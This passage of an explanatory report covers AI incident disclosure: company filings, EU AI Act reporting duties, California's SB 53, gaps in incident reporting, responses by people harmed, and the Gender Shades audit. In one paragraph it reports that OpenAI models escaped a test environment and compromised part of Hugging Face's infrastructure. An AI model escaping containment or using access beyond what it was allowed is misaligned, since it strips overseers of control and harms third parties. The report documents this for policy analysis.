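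The share of incidents whose risk type companies did not disclose was 50 per cent overall, but it fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For demeaning or discriminatory output that affected groups, the share fell from 85 per cent before 2024 to 3 per cent from 2024 onward. Part of this progress may be superficial, since a general warning that a company's AI could produce biased content counts as disclosure for many different incidents.

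Companies' filings warned investors that something might go wrong but rarely mentioned incidents that had already happened. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7 per cent), and only 23 incidents led to a revision that referred to the specific technology, product or harm.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies should also have to disclose serious effects on other people, even when those effects cost the company nothing, an approach called *double materiality*. One objection is that the SEC exists to protect investors, and that AI law should protect everyone else. Authorities could also make harm expensive for companies. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and the self-driving car company Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues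 attribute such changes to pressure from courts, regulators and the press, not to securities filings.

### Reporting duties in law

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act contains the broadest reporting duty for the harms covered here. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or welfare decisions, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Deployers must tell the provider about a serious incident "immediately", which draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident.

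Separate rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models, and two American states have laws for companies that develop frontier models.

| Law | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
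| AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 (frontier models) | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control that causes injury or death | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

New York has adopted California's definition, which would exclude almost every case described so far, including wrongful arrests, refused benefits and fake nudes.

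Article 73 covers more of these harms, but it probably has little practical effect yet. Its starting date is 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. However, it depends on the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which have been postponed to December 2027. Orrick explains that systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool without the tool's provider ever having to report under Article 73.

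The duty to report incidents involving general-purpose models already applies, and the first cases to test it have been accidents at AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required a report in this case but may not in future ones. By late November, the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

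### What the reports may leave out

A duty to report a harm works only if somebody notices the harm. If a hiring tool marks down disabled applicants, that could be a reportable breach of fundamental-rights law, but the applicants, the employer and the provider may all be unaware of it. Automated monitoring can't detect every harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents. Those incidents were faults in the services, and such faults are probably easier to detect than discrimination.

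The European Commission's report template covers harm to users, whereas the OECD's covers harm to a wider range of people. A provider could fill in the Commission's form correctly and leave out a girl whose classmate made a fake nude of her. It is also unclear how to count a recurring failure. A faulty benefits model might be counted as one incident or 40,000, and the choice would affect how serious the problem looks.

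Article 73 does not cover near misses. Some researchers want companies to report them, along with minor incidents, because small harms can add up and near misses can show where a serious accident is likely. But an authority that received every cancelled weapons alert would need staff to read them, and might overlook the important ones. Requiring companies to report regular totals of near misses, with details of only the most serious, would reduce the work.

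According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance lists early warning, accountability, prompt correction and public trust among the aims of reporting. Yet providers report to authorities, not to the public. Confidentiality may encourage providers to be candid, as it does in NASA's scheme. But if the authorities don't publish their findings, other developers cannot learn from them.

### What harmed people do for themselves

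People harmed by AI often act before any company or regulator does. DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024), in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, collected 96 cases from research, news and social media, and identified 169 responses by people with no direct control over the system. They grouped the responses by purpose:

- **Protecting** themselves or others. Food delivery riders in China ignored the app's suggested routes and used shortcuts they knew.
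- **Pressuring** those in charge. Business owners filed almost 700 complaints with American regulators about how Yelp filtered their reviews.
- **Strengthening** their position. A resident of Rotterdam asked for the data behind their welfare-fraud score.

One action can serve several purposes. Uber and Lyft drivers turned off their apps at the same time to simulate a shortage, which raised their fares and put pressure on the companies.

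The quickest response is usually for people to protect themselves, but this doesn't change the system. Some Booking.com users who thought its formula inflated hotel ratings entered lower scores to compensate. The formula could not produce a rating below 2.5, so they could not give a terrible hotel the rating they thought it deserved. Drivers who depend on an app for income also can't simply stop using it.

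Public pressure can get an algorithm's decisions reversed. In 2020 British authorities withdrew A-level grades calculated by an algorithm after students protested, and used teachers' assessments instead. DeVrio and colleagues did not measure how often each kind of response works, and their search was more likely to find cases that had a public record. They also note that the work of testing a system, documenting its faults and persuading officials often falls on the people it has already harmed.

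### When publicity changed face analysis software

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, found that face detection software recognised her dark-skinned face only when she wore a white mask. She then led *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses a person's sex, and the audit publicly named the three companies it tested. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Raji and Buolamwini, retested those companies' products on the same portraits and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

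| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, retest |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved greatly by the retest, and all three did better than Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. This is unusually good evidence that publicity changed AI systems. It isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first audit, and the named companies might have improved anyway. They may also have concentrated on portraits like those in the audit, so the gains could be smaller on other photographs.

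The audit was possible because anyone could buy access to the software and test it. A rejected tenant or benefit claimant usually can't submit 1,000 trial applications to see how the score changes, so they need help from a regulator, a court or a cooperative deployer to get the evidence.
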